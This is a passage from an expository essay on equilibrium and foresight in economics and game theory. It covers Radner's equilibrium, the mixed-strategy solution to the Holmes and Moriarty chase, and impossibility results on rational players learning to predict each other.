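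How much a single chase damages the theory depends on how strictly one applies the definition of equilibrium. Hayek asked in a note whether every individual must be right, or whether it was enough for people's errors to cancel out so that the usual quantities of goods still reached the market. He thought equilibrium in the strict sense requires everyone to be right. By that standard, one smuggler who fails to foresee where the customs officers are waiting can keep an entire country out of equilibrium. Under the looser standard, the brandy market can be in equilibrium even though no smuggler knows whether he will be caught. If smugglers send 1,000 barrels a month and the officers seize about 100, merchants can count on about 900 and correctly predict the price. Hayek allowed that the looser standard might occasionally be useful. It seems better for studying markets, because an economist can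 still predict the price of brandy while admitting that the smugglers and officers cannot foresee each other's moves.

### Radner's equilibrium of plans, prices and price expectations

Hayek had not proved that compatible plans exist even in an ordinary market. The American economist Roy Radner proved that they exist in one kind of economy in *Existence of Equilibrium of Plans, Prices, and Price Expectations* (1972). He began from a model by Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu in which people trade everything in advance. In Glasner's example, one of its goods might be an ice cream cone in Washington at 2 pm on 4 July 2020, delivered only if the temperature is above 90 degrees. If there is a market for every good, date and event, people know all the prices before anything happens and do not have to foresee any, as if Walras's rounds of tickets covered the entire future.

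Radner instead assumed that markets open one after another and never cover everything, so people have to plan using the prices they expect. His equilibrium consists of today's prices, a set of expected future prices that everyone shares, and a plan for each person. Each plan must be the best for that person at those prices, given what he can afford at each date, and the plans must be compatible with one another.

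People share price expectations, in Radner's sense, if they expect the same price *in the same event*. They do not have to agree on how likely the event is. Suppose a baker and a miller are planning for next year:

| Event | Price per sack both expect | Baker plans to buy | Miller plans to sell | Baker's probability | Miller's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good harvest | $20 | 300 sacks | 300 sacks | 90% | 60% |
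| Drought | $35 | 200 sacks | 200 sacks | 10% | 40% |

The baker's average forecast is 0.9 × $20 + 0.1 × $35 = $21.50, and the miller's is 0.6 × $20 + 0.4 × $35 = $26. Their forecasts differ, but both can carry out their plans whether or not there is a drought. Neither has to know in advance whether a drought will occur or how likely the other thinks one is. If they expected different prices in a drought, at least one of them would be wrong when a drought came.

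Hayek's equilibrium required people to expect the same outside events, so an unexpected drought would have disturbed it. Radner's traders have already planned for a drought. Radner proved that his kind of equilibrium exists under assumptions about technology and preferences similar to Arrow and Debreu's, but it can fail to exist if the model has no provision for eliminating unprofitable enterprises.

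Glasner treats Radner's equilibrium as a technically sophisticated version of Hayek's, though he has seen no evidence that Hayek influenced Radner. In one respect Radner's traders need more foresight. Hayek's baker has to be right only about what he will encounter in carrying out his plan, while Radner's also has to know the price of flour in a drought that may never come. In a later essay that Glasner quotes, Radner calls this approach "perfect foresight" and concedes that it seems to require powers of imagination and computation "far beyond what is realistic". His traders still have much less foresight than Morgenstern's demigods, because they do not know which events will happen.

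Radner therefore suggested weaker assumptions, such as those of the temporary equilibrium that Hicks introduced in 1939. In a temporary equilibrium, today's markets clear even though people disagree about tomorrow's prices. This partly answers Morgenstern's question of whether equilibrium is possible when foresight is faulty and varies from person to person. Today's buyers and sellers can all complete their trades, but some will have to revise their plans later. Glasner adds that if expectations differ too much, even a temporary equilibrium may not exist.

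Radner's theorem does not solve the Holmes and Moriarty problem. Radner's traders choose their best plans at given prices, so a baker does not have to outguess any particular miller. Holmes's best plan depends on what Moriarty will do, and Moriarty is trying to outguess him. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found an equilibrium for this case by letting the two men choose at random.

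## Random choice as an answer to Holmes and Moriarty

The four premises behind the paradox cannot all be true, and game theorists usually give up the first, that each man makes a definite choice, and let each choose at random instead. The Hungarian mathematician John von Neumann (1903–1957) had worked out the mathematics for this in parlour games before Morgenstern published his 1935 paper.

### Mixed strategies and the minimax theorem

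A *pure strategy* is a choice made without chance, such as getting off at Dover. A *mixed strategy* is a choice made by chance with fixed probabilities. Holmes would use a mixed strategy if he drew his ticket from a hat containing three tickets to Canterbury and two to Dover. In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in poker between two people.

Card players thought of choosing at random long before economists did. Fillion (2015), in *The Eighteenth-Century Origins of the Concept of Mixed-Strategy Equilibrium in Game Theory*, traces the first known calculation to an amateur named Waldegrave, who discussed a game called le Her in letters that the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort printed in 1713. In the two-player version, Pierre deals one card to Paul and one to himself, and the higher card wins. Before they compare, Paul may swap cards with Pierre, and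 Pierre may then swap his card for the top card of the deck. Both should keep high cards and swap low ones. The only doubtful cards are a 7 for Paul and an 8 for Pierre. Fillion calculates Paul's chances of winning:

| | Pierre keeps an 8 | Pierre swaps an 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Paul keeps a 7 | 51.19% | 51.29% |
| Paul swaps a 7 | 51.37% | 51.19% |

If Paul keeps his 7s, Pierre should keep his 8s. Paul should then swap his 7s, so Pierre should swap his 8s, and Paul should go back to keeping his 7s. Holmes and Moriarty are in the same position. The cycle stops if the players choose at random, with Paul keeping a 7 about five times in eight and Pierre keeping an 8 about three times in eight, because neither can then gain by changing.

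In 1921 the French mathematician Émile Borel solved games with a small number of pure strategies. Von Neumann presented a general proof at Göttingen in 1926 and published it in 1928. The economist Michael Carter (1988) recounts in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* that when Maurice Fréchet credited Borel in 1953 with founding game theory, von Neumann objected that Borel had been unable to prove the decisive theorem.

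This *minimax theorem* covers every zero-sum game in which two players each have a finite number of pure strategies. Each such game has a *value*. One player has a mixed strategy that wins at least this amount on average, whatever the other does, and the other has one that loses at most this amount on average, whatever the first does. So each can announce his probabilities in advance without doing any worse.

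### How Morgenstern came to work with von Neumann

Sakai (2021) recounts in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and Theory of Games* that the mathematician Eduard Čech read Morgenstern's 1935 paper and then told him about von Neumann's theorem. Morgenstern was visiting American universities when the Nazis dismissed him in 1938, and he stayed in Princeton, where von Neumann worked at the Institute for Advanced Study.

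After Morgenstern gave a talk on business cycles in February 1939, von Neumann and the physicist Niels Bohr invited him to tea and discussed games with him. Morgenstern later explained the Holmes problem to von Neumann, who said he had not worked on games since 1928. Morgenstern studied von Neumann's 1928 paper and wrote a much longer version of it. When von Neumann saw this in 1940, he suggested that they write it together. They planned a pamphlet of about 100 pages, but *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, published in September 1944, had more than 600.

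On this account von Neumann returned to games because of Morgenstern. The historian Leonard gives more weight to politics, arguing that von Neumann, who came from a Jewish family in Budapest, returned partly out of despair at the breakdown of European society and now wanted to understand social order as well as poker. The mathematics was von Neumann's in any case, since the book attributes the theory of games to "one of us" and dates it to 1928 and 1940–41. Morgenstern brought the economic questions, and they hoped to show that typical problems of economic behaviour are identical to suitable games.

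### Solving the chase

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assigned each outcome a number measuring how good it is for Moriarty. They treated the chase as zero-sum, so Holmes's payoff is the same number with the opposite sign.

| | Holmes at Dover | Holmes at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty at Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty gets 100 if he catches and kills Holmes, −50 if Holmes reaches the Continent, and 0 if he goes on to Dover while Holmes gets off at Canterbury, since Holmes is then alive but still in England. Doyle's story does not determine these numbers. They imply that Moriarty is indifferent between the 0 outcome and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of killing Holmes and a two-in-three chance of losing him to the Continent, because 1/3 × 100 − 2/3 × 50 = 0.

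Let *q* be the probability that Moriarty goes to Dover. If Holmes also goes to Dover, Moriarty's average payoff is

100*q* − 50(1 − *q*) = 150*q* − 50.

If Holmes gets off at Canterbury, it is

0 × *q* + 100(1 − *q*) = 100 − 100*q*.

The first amount rises with *q* and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. They are equal when 250*q* = 150, or *q* = 0.6, and both are then 40. With any other odds, Holmes could keep Moriarty's average below 40. For example, if Moriarty went to Dover 70 per cent of the time, Holmes could get off at Canterbury and cut the average to 30.

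Let *p* be the probability that Holmes goes to Dover. Moriarty's average payoff is 100*p* if he goes to Dover too, and −50*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 − 150*p* if he stops at Canterbury. Holmes wants to make the larger of these as small as possible, so he also chooses *p* to make them equal. This gives *p* = 0.4, and both payoffs are again 40, so the value of the game is 40.

Moriarty should go to Dover with a probability of 60 per cent, and Holmes with a probability of 40 per cent. Because they choose independently, the chance of each outcome is the product of two probabilities:

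| | Holmes at Dover (40%) | Holmes at Canterbury (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty at Dover (60%) | Moriarty catches Holmes: 24% | Holmes is still in England: 36% |
| Moriarty at Canterbury (40%) | Holmes reaches the Continent: 16% | Moriarty catches Holmes: 24% |

Moriarty catches Holmes 48 per cent of the time. Moriarty's average payoff is 0.48 × 100 − 0.16 × 50 = 40.

Holmes usually avoids Dover, the only station from which he can escape completely, because Moriarty most wants to prevent that escape and is therefore more likely to go there. If Moriarty's payoff from an escape to the Continent were −100 instead of −50, he would go to Dover two times in three, and Holmes only one time in three.

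Holmes could also toss a fair coin. Scientific American puts his chance of survival at 50 per cent if both men toss coins and 52 per cent if both use the solution. This is a poor reason to prefer the solution, because Moriarty's average payoff is only 37.5 when both men toss coins, which is slightly better for Holmes than the solution. But Moriarty has no reason to toss a coin. If he knows that Holmes is doing so, he can go straight to Dover and average 50.

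### What each man can foresee

The two mixed strategies are best replies to each other, so Holmes and Moriarty are in equilibrium. If Holmes expects Moriarty to expect 40 per cent, he has no reason to depart from 40 per cent, and the same is true at every further step in the chain of guesses. With pure strategies the chain never ended, but a probability can settle between certainty of one station and certainty of the other, as Muth's price settled between too high and too low.

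Each man can therefore know the other's odds. Holmes could even telegraph his odds to Moriarty, who would still average a payoff of 40 at either station, as long as Holmes did not reveal which ticket he drew from the hat.

If Moriarty can foresee the ticket, he gets off wherever Holmes does and scores 100 every time, whatever odds Holmes uses. If instead only Holmes can foresee Moriarty's act, Moriarty does best to go to Dover. Holmes will then get off at Canterbury and Moriarty will score 0, whereas if Moriarty got off at Canterbury, Holmes would go on to Dover and Moriarty would score −50.

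These scores are also what the two men can guarantee themselves with pure strategies. Moriarty can guarantee himself at least 0 by going to Dover, but Holmes might lose 100 whichever station he picks. The textbook chapter *Two-person zero-sum games* shows that the first number can never exceed the second and is usually lower. In the chase, the result depends on who can foresee whom and can be anywhere from 0 to 100. When neither man can foresee the other's act, mixed strategies bring both numbers to 40.

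Von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution makes equilibrium possible by giving Holmes and Moriarty less than perfect foresight. Morgenstern had meant perfect foresight to be unlimited, so it would include knowing which ticket is drawn from the hat, and two men with that ability would still contradict each other. The solution was a good answer to the question Morgenstern had left open in 1935, whether equilibrium is possible when foresight is faulty.

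Fillion notes that the American mathematician John Nash extended von Neumann's result in 1950 to every game with a finite number of players and pure strategies, whether or not it is zero-sum. The smugglers and customs officers therefore have an equilibrium too, as long as they choose among a finite number of beaches.

### Whether Holmes was "48% dead"

Von Neumann and Morgenstern discussed Holmes's escape at Canterbury in a footnote, which Carter quotes in full. They excused Doyle for ignoring mixed strategies, since Doyle at least had each man make his more probable choice. But they found Holmes's complete victory somewhat misleading, because the odds favour Moriarty and Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves Victoria. They also referred readers to Morgenstern's earlier suggestion that the trip is unnecessary, because the loser could be determined before the start.

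Carter calls this footnote extraordinary. Before the journey, Holmes has a 48 per cent chance of dying, but afterwards he is either alive or dead. Carter therefore thinks a game theorist could find no fault with Doyle's story, and he advises Holmes to insist on playing the game out. He concludes that von Neumann and Morgenstern had not immediately absorbed the implications of their own theory.

He is right on the substance. Doyle's ending has a probability of 36 per cent, which makes it the most likely of the four combinations of stations. Holmes's escape no more contradicts the theory than a win at roulette contradicts the casino's advantage. The remark about the unnecessary trip is a worse mistake than the joke about Holmes being 48 per cent dead. Two perfect chess players might skip their game if both could work out who would win, but Holmes and Moriarty can work out only the odds, so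 they still have to make their random choices.

Even the claim that the odds favour Moriarty can mislead, since Holmes is slightly more likely to live than to die. It means only that Moriarty would rather play this game than be certain of the outcome that scores 0, in which Holmes stays alive in England. But one imprecise footnote is weak evidence that von Neumann and Morgenstern misunderstood their theory, since they calculated the odds correctly.

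Sakai objects instead that drawing lots makes no sense in a contest that happens only once. He cannot imagine Moriarty stopping in the middle of a desperate pursuit to draw one of five tickets, and he thinks a man of Holmes's character would simply make a decision. He also doubts that anyone in such a situation knows the probabilities. Keynes wrote that people often act from "animal spirits", a spontaneous urge to do something, and Sakai finds this a better description of the two men.

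This may be good psychology, but it doesn't show that randomising is pointless in a single contest. A man who decides by temperament is predictable to anyone who knows his temperament, and that could get Holmes killed the first time. The average payoffs don't assume that the men will repeat the journey, either. Von Neumann and Morgenstern developed their theory of expected utility to value a single gamble for the person taking it. Sakai's doubt about the probabilities is more serious, because the solution requires each man to be right about the other's odds.

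### Why Holmes would keep to the odds

The most troublesome objection is that Holmes has no reason to choose at random with exactly a two-in-five chance of going to Dover. When Moriarty goes to Dover 60 per cent of the time, Holmes loses 40 on average whether he goes to Dover or Canterbury, so he would do equally well by always going to Dover or by choosing in any other way. Yet if he always went to Dover, Moriarty would want to go there every time too, and the equilibrium would break down.

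Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, prove that in any mixed equilibrium, every pure strategy played with positive probability is itself a best reply. They also point out that people who randomise usually want to influence others. A tax authority audits at random and wants taxpayers to know it, because the risk keeps them honest. Unlike Holmes in equilibrium, it cares a great deal about the odds it chooses.

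The blog post *Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games* gives Holmes a reason to care which odds he chooses. Suppose he believes that Moriarty will correctly estimate his odds, whatever they are, and give the best reply. If Holmes goes to Dover half the time, Moriarty will go to Dover and average 50. If Holmes goes there only 30 per cent of the time, Moriarty will stop at Canterbury and average 55. At 40 per cent Moriarty averages 40, the least Holmes can hold him to, so Holmes has a reason to choose exactly 40 per cent.

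The argument is sound only against an opponent that perceptive. Doyle's Holmes thinks Moriarty's intelligence has limits and expects him to go to Dover. If Holmes is right, getting off at Canterbury for certain gives Moriarty 0, while drawing from the hat would give him 40. The mixed strategy protects Holmes from a Moriarty who can work out his odds, but gives up part of his advantage over one who can't.

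Other theorists have tried to explain the odds without supposing that anybody randomises. Morris (2008), in *Purification*, describes the best-known attempt, by the economist John Harsanyi in 1973. Harsanyi assumed that each player's payoffs vary slightly from one occasion to the next, in ways only that player knows.

Suppose that seeing Canterbury Cathedral adds a bonus of between 0 and 1 to Holmes's payoff there, depending on his mood, and that sea air does the same for Moriarty at Dover. Each bonus is equally likely to take any value in this range, and each man knows his own mood but not the other's. In equilibrium, Holmes goes to Canterbury whenever his bonus is above about 0.4, and Moriarty goes to Dover whenever his is above about 0.4. Holmes therefore goes to Dover 39.8 per cent of the time and Moriarty 59.8 per cent. Neither man tosses a coin, and each nearly always has a definite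 reason for his choice. The smaller the range of bonuses, the closer these figures come to 40 and 60 per cent.

Tiny preferences can decide between the two stations because the stations are otherwise equally good. But Harsanyi's answer works only if each man knows how the other's moods vary. Osborne and Rubinstein discuss a related idea, in which people's choices depend on private facts that do not affect their payoffs. They object that such behaviour is fragile, because if a manager's decisions depend on his breakfast, a change in the price of eggs can make everyone else's expectations of him wrong. Harsanyi's answer has a similar weakness. If Holmes loses interest in cathedrals and Moriarty doesn't know it, Moriarty will have the wrong odds for Holmes's choice.

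The odds could also describe the shares of a population instead of one person's random choice. For example, 40 per cent of smugglers might always use one beach and 60 per cent always use another. A customs officer who meets a smuggler at random then faces the same odds as if that smuggler had chosen a beach by drawing a ticket. This reading suits the smugglers better than Holmes. Osborne and Rubinstein note that it also has to explain what keeps the proportions stable.

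Finally, the odds could be beliefs. Holmes makes a definite choice, perhaps for excellent reasons, and "40 per cent Dover" is how likely Moriarty thinks it is that Holmes will go there. Likewise, "60 per cent Dover" is Holmes's belief about Moriarty. Neither man randomises, so neither needs a reason to. These beliefs are in equilibrium if each man considers possible only the choices that would be best for the other, given what the other believes.

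This reading fits the problem of foresight better than the others, since it explicitly treats the probabilities as a measure of what the two men do not know. But as Osborne and Rubinstein observe, the theory then predicts very little. Either station is a best reply for either man, so any of the four outcomes is consistent with it. The theory also does not explain how Moriarty came to believe in 40 per cent, or why Holmes should know that he does. Unless the two men can deduce these beliefs, they would have to learn them from experience.

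## Whether rational players can learn to predict each other

Holmes and Moriarty travelled only once, so neither could learn from experience of the other. Theorists who study learning instead imagine people who play the same game every day forever and see each other's choices afterwards. In one such game, matching pennies, Anna and Ben each put down a coin, showing heads or tails. Anna wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ, so Anna is in Moriarty's position and Ben is in Holmes's. If every win is worth a dollar, the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, with heads half of the time.

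Players who do not start with the right odds may try to find them by watching each other. Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, explains why this is harder than learning about the weather. What Anna learns about Ben changes how she plays, and Ben sees this and may change too, so "the act of learning changes the thing to be learned".

### The grain of truth

In a repeated game, a strategy specifies a player's action, or the odds of each possible action, after every possible record of earlier days. Before the first day, each player assigns probabilities to the strategies the other might be using. As the days pass, they use Bayes's rule to raise the probability of the strategies that fit what they have seen and lower that of the others.

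Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that such players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that each player gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other actually uses. Suppose Ben alternates, starting with tails. Anna thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that he is doing this and a 99 per cent chance that he tosses a fair coin every day. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing his pattern over ten days, so after ten days Anna thinks it 91 per cent likely that he is alternating. After twenty days she is 99.99 per cent sure. But if she had initially given alternation no probability, she would have continued to believe that he was tossing a coin, however long he alternated.

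If Ben really does toss a coin, Anna predicts him as well as anyone could by expecting heads with a probability of one half. She can learn to predict him in this sense without calling every toss correctly.

Kalai and Lehrer also showed that if players know their own payoffs and always choose what is best given their beliefs, their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. This would explain how people arrive at the right odds. The result holds for games that go on forever, but Sandroni and Werlang found in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that the same condition does not guarantee near-equilibrium play when the game is long but finite.

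The condition is also harder to meet than it looks, because Anna must have thought of Ben's strategy before the first day. If Ben is rational, that strategy is a best reply to his own beliefs about Anna, and it includes everything he would do as he learned more about her.

### Best replies that nobody expected

In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996), the economist John Nachbar gives a small example in which caution, meaning an open mind about what the other player might do, is not enough to supply the grain of truth. Anna and Ben each consider three strategies possible for the other: always heads, always tails, or a fair coin every day. If Ben used any of these, Anna would learn to predict him, and he would likewise learn to predict her.

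But none of the three strategies is a best reply to these beliefs, because none of them uses what a player learns. Anna does better to see what Ben shows on the first day and match it from then on. If he shows heads, he either always shows heads, in which case she will win every day after that, or tosses a coin, in which case it does not matter what she does. Ben reasons in the same way and from the second day shows the opposite of Anna's first choice.

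Suppose Anna and Ben both show heads on the first day. From then on Anna shows heads and Ben shows tails, so Ben wins every time. On the second day Anna learns that Ben does not always show heads, and concludes that he is tossing a coin. She will still think so after he has shown tails a thousand times in a row, because she never considered a strategy that starts with heads and then switches to tails for good.

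Nachbar proved that considering more strategies does not help Anna as long as the players' beliefs are what he calls neutral. Roughly, the players must consider the same kinds of strategy possible for each other, whatever the payoffs are. If they consider a strategy possible, they must also consider trivial variants of it possible, such as one that shows tails wherever the original shows heads. Beliefs that cover every strategy up to some level of complexity are neutral.

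They fail because Ben must have ruled out every definite strategy that is a best reply for Anna. If he considers a definite strategy possible for her, then because beliefs are neutral, she considers it possible that he works out what it will do each day and does the opposite. If he did, she would lose every day. She would also learn to predict him, so she would eventually foresee her losses and still keep playing the same way. That cannot be a best reply, since she could break even by tossing a coin. A random strategy does not help, because it can be a best reply only if every definite strategy it might produce is one too.

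In the summary of the published version, Nachbar (1997) wrote that both players end up using strategies that the other had ruled out from the start. This holds in matching pennies however patient the players are. In other games where no option is always at least as good as the rest, Nachbar proved it for players who care little about the future. He extended the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003).

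Nachbar did not conclude that learning must fail, or even that failure is likely. If Anna and Ben each start out certain that the other tosses a fair coin, they may both toss coins and be right. But then they started in equilibrium and learned nothing from experience.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar need not have required players to be able to learn every strategy they consider possible, because play will converge to equilibrium if they can learn the strategies that rational players would actually choose. Norman shows that rational players can meet this weaker requirement in an important class of games, including coordination games like the one with the two friends looking for each other. This makes sense because a friend who acts on a prediction helps to make it true, whereas a player in matching pennies who acts on a prediction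 gives the other a reason to prove it wrong.

### Pennies with private prizes

Nachbar's result still depends on what the players believe at the start. The statistician Dean Foster and the economist Peyton Young found one that does not. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), they let the players learn in any way they like, and change the prizes in matching pennies:

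| | Ben shows heads | Ben shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Anna shows heads | Ben buys Anna an ice cream cone | Anna buys Ben a coke |
| Anna shows tails | Anna buys Ben a bag of chips | Ben buys Anna a milk shake |

Each player has fixed tastes, and knows how much he or she likes each prize and minds paying for it, but does not know the other's tastes. This small uncertainty matters because a player's equilibrium odds depend on the *other* player's tastes. Anna has to choose heads just often enough to leave Ben indifferent between heads and tails, and she cannot work out how often that is without knowing his tastes.

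Suppose first that both care only about today. Ben has alternated tails and heads for ten days, so Anna predicts tails for the eleventh and decides to show tails herself. But if Ben also predicts well, he foresees this and shows heads, and Anna's prediction fails. As in the chase, every prediction that leads to a definite act fails in this way, so both can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random.

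A perfectly rational player chooses at random only if the two options are *exactly* equally good. Suppose a bag of chips is worth 10 to Ben and a coke 12, while paying for a cone costs him 10 and paying for a milk shake costs him 11. If he expects Anna to show heads with probability *p*, his average payoff from heads is

−10*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 20*p*,

and from tails it is

12*p* − 11(1 − *p*) = 23*p* − 11.

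These are equal only if *p* = 21/43, about 48.8 per cent. If Ben's forecast is exactly 48.8 per cent rather than 21/43, heads gives him 0.240 and tails 0.224, so he shows heads for certain.

His forecast will almost certainly not be exactly 21/43. A day can end in four ways, so after ten days there are 1,048,576 possible records of play, and his method of forecasting can give at most that many different forecasts for the eleventh day. But his tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range. For any one forecast, the tastes that would leave him exactly indifferent are like a line drawn on a dartboard. The line has no width, so a dart thrown at random has no chance of landing on it, or on any of a million such lines. The same argument applies to every later day. Foster and Young credit it to James Jordan, who used it in 1993 to show that short-sighted players cannot learn equilibria in which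 they choose at random. They also conclude that, every day, at least one of the two players is predicting badly.

### The theorem and its proof

Patient players are harder to analyze, because they might reward and punish each other over many days in ways both could learn to predict. Foster and Young's theorem covers them too. It starts with a two-player zero-sum game that has a finite number of options, all of which the players use with positive probability in every equilibrium. Before the first day, small random amounts, positive or negative, are added to the payoffs once, drawn from a continuous range of width λ. Both players know the range, but each sees only his or her own payoffs.

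The players then play forever. Each maximises expected payoffs exactly and may discount the future at any rate. They may use any forecasting rule, Bayesian or not, that uses only the actions they have observed.

Foster and Young conclude that, if λ is small enough, then for almost all payoffs that chance could have picked, at least one player is certain never to learn to predict the other. Play also fails to come close to a Nash equilibrium. Their standard of prediction is quite lenient, because it allows bad forecasts as long as they become rare. For games in general, they prove only that prediction has some chance, possibly tiny, of failing when normally distributed errors disturb the payoffs of any finite game.

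The proof for matching pennies, with wins worth about 1 and losses about −1, assumes that both players do learn to predict and derives a contradiction:

1. If both learn to predict, there must eventually be a run of days, as long as we like, on which both forecasts are almost certain to be accurate.
2. Anna's gains are almost exactly Ben's losses. So if both forecast accurately, their expected payoffs add up to roughly zero. Each can get roughly zero by tossing a coin, so neither expects less than that, and therefore neither can expect much more.
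3. If Anna were nearly certain to show heads tomorrow, Ben would foresee it, show tails and win almost a full point. He could then toss coins from the next day on. This would give him an expected payoff well above zero, which step 2 rules out. So Anna has to choose at random tomorrow, and so does Ben. The same is true on every day of the run.
4. If Anna is willing to choose at random on every day of the run, she must be indifferent between showing heads on all of those days and showing tails on all of them. When the run is long, discounting makes whatever happens afterwards almost irrelevant. The advantage of heads then rises steadily with the payoffs she gets from heads, so it is exactly zero for at most one value of those payoffs. The probability that chance picked that value is zero.

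Step 4 concerns a single record of play. But the possible records can be numbered one, two, three and so on, and a sum of zeros is zero even with infinitely many terms. So the probability that both players learn to predict is zero. Similar reasoning rules out play that stays close to equilibrium, because every equilibrium of the repeated game requires both players to choose at random every day.

Equilibrium and prediction are compatible when both players know that each win is worth a dollar, but they become incompatible if each player is unsure of the other's payoffs by even a fraction of a cent.

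### Good odds and bad forecasts

The theorem sounds less alarming given what Foster and Young count as a bad forecast. Suppose Anna expects heads with probability one half, but Ben's tastes make him certain to show heads. Foster and Young would say she has predicted badly, since her odds are far from what he intends to do. Yet one half may be the best estimate anyone could make without knowing his tastes. Foster and Young note that if players draw the correct conclusions from everything they have seen, their forecasts may still converge to equilibrium odds, as Jordan showed. Those odds are still far from what almost any particular opponent intends to do.

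In Harsanyi's version of the chase, too, each man knew only the odds of what the other would do, and that was enough for equilibrium. So whether Foster and Young's result is disturbing depends on what we want from prediction. It is bad news if we want people to foresee acts, as Morgenstern did, but an insurer or a customs officer might be satisfied with the odds.

An outside observer may also see regular patterns in the play. In fictitious play, a simple learning method, each player assumes that the other will show heads as often in future as in the past, and chooses the best reply. In matching pennies, the shares of heads and tails then approach 50 per cent, although neither player chooses at random. In some games with more options, fictitious play produces cycles. Nachbar remarks that an outside analyst can easily see these cycles, but the players never notice them because they look only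 for fixed odds.

If Anna and Ben are short-sighted, an outside observer who knew their tastes and forecasting methods could, like the stationmaster at Victoria, work out every move in advance.

### Players who are almost rational

Young later examined which of the theorem's assumptions are essential. One is that payoffs can lie anywhere in a continuous range. If Anna knew that Ben valued every prize at a whole number of cents, she could design a forecasting method that allowed for each possibility, and the theorem might not hold. Young does not think this does much to avoid the theorem's conclusion, since people rarely know one another's payoffs with any precision.

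The other essential assumption is that players maximise exactly, for which Young sees little or no evidence. Someone who almost maximises shows heads somewhat more often when heads is somewhat better, and uses both when his forecast is close to 21/43, instead of switching from certain heads to certain tails at that point. He can therefore choose at random without being exactly indifferent, and the contradiction no longer follows. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, had already used Harsanyi's idea of varying payoffs to study how players might learn to randomise.

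In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Foster and Young modelled players who are nearly rational and test hypotheses about each other. Anna begins with a random hypothesis, say that Ben shows heads 30 per cent of the time, and plays a nearly best reply to it. Every so often she tests it by recording his choices over a long period. She keeps the hypothesis if the share of heads is close enough to 30 per cent, and otherwise picks a new one at random. Ben does the same. As Young reports, if the tests are long enough and the tolerance for error is small enough, the players are close to equilibrium nearly every day, whatever the game. If they also lengthen the tests and reduce the tolerance slowly enough, their play converges to equilibrium.

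A slight departure from perfect rationality makes learning possible, but the players learn by blind search, discarding bad hypotheses until they happen on ones that fit each other. Young gives no estimate of how long this takes, and a result about what happens eventually may be of little use to people who play a few hundred times.

Another approach keeps players rational but adds a small random component to their beliefs, much as Harsanyi's moods did to payoffs. *Learning with Hazy Beliefs* shows that such players come arbitrarily close to equilibrium with probability one if they predict well and give best replies.

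Hayek had defined equilibrium by correct expectations, but players can come close to it without forming any. In regret testing, another method that Young describes, Anna picks some odds at random and keeps to them for a long time. She then works out how much better she would have done by always showing heads, or always tails. If she would have done a lot better, she picks new odds. When both players in a two-player game do this with long enough trials, they too are close to equilibrium nearly all the time. Neither has to know what the other wants, or even that there is another player.

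This approach also has limits. Young cites a theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that no rule leads to equilibrium with certainty in every game if players do not know each other's payoffs and base their choices only on a fixed number of recent days of play. The theorem does not apply to regret testing, because Anna also remembers which odds she is currently trying. Young calls the line between the possible and the impossible a fine one, and small differences like this determine whether a method can work.

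### Working it out instead of watching

Nachbar describes a 1987 argument by the economist Ken Binmore about whether players can deduce each other's choices without learning from experience. Binmore pictured each player as a procedure that receives a description of the other player's procedure and returns a choice. An ideal procedure would return a best reply to any opponent in any game. No such procedure can exist if choices have to be definite. In matching pennies, two players who both used it would make definite choices that were best replies to each other, and the game has no such pair of choices. David Canning showed in 1992 that ideal procedures are possible in many games that do have such pairs, if the procedures only have to deal with a restricted class of opponents. But the restriction has to include a rule for choosing among equilibria, as if the two friends had agreed beforehand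 to meet at Canterbury.

Nachbar found a similar limit for players who learn. Suppose Anna, to be as open-minded as possible, gives some probability to every deterministic strategy that a computer program could carry out for Ben. Then no program can compute her best reply, or even a reply that is close to best after every possible history of play. To do so, the program would need a complete list of these strategies, and no program can produce one. For any list a program produces, we could write a new strategy that does the opposite of the first entry on day one, the opposite of the second on day two, and so on, and is therefore missing from the list.

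Anna could make do with a shorter list that a program can produce. A program can then compute a nearly best reply, but if Ben's list is of the same kind as hers, her reply will not be on it. (Reflective oracles, idealised devices from later work on artificial agents, are one attempt to get around this obstacle.)

Zambrano (2004), in *An Impossible Trinity for Interactive Epistemology*, shows that the difficulty remains even when players are not modeled as computer programs. He considers players who think about each other's *decision rules*, meaning what the other would do for each belief he might have. Two brewers, for instance, might each earn most by producing half the difference between 90 barrels and the other's output. If each believes that the other will make 30 barrels whatever he expects his rival to make, both make 30 and both are right about the other's output. But both are wrong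 about the other's rule, because a brewer who expected his rival to make 20 would make 35.

If players considered more complicated rules possible, their own best rules would become even more complicated. Zambrano proves that this problem is general to games where no option is always at least as good as every other. If players in these games consider a sufficiently diverse set of rules possible, and could in principle infer each other's choices, then none of the rules they consider possible is rational.

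This does not contradict Aumann and Brandenburger, who required players to know each other's choices but not how they reached them. The brewers are in equilibrium and have correct foresight in Hayek's sense, though their foresight is partly accidental. If the price of barley rises and both have to reconsider, each will need to know how the other responds to a change, and both are wrong about that.

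## Predicting someone who knows or can work out the prediction

The players in matching pennies, like Holmes and Moriarty, each try to predict the other. In the 1960s philosophers studied a simpler case, in which one person makes a prediction and the other only wants to prove it wrong. Suppose a psychologist predicts whether Ruth will order tea or coffee, and Ruth cares more about fooling him than about what she drinks. If he tells her that he expects tea, she will order coffee. He could seal the prediction in an envelope until she has ordered, but Michael Scriven (1965) argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that even this may not help.

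### Working out a secret prediction

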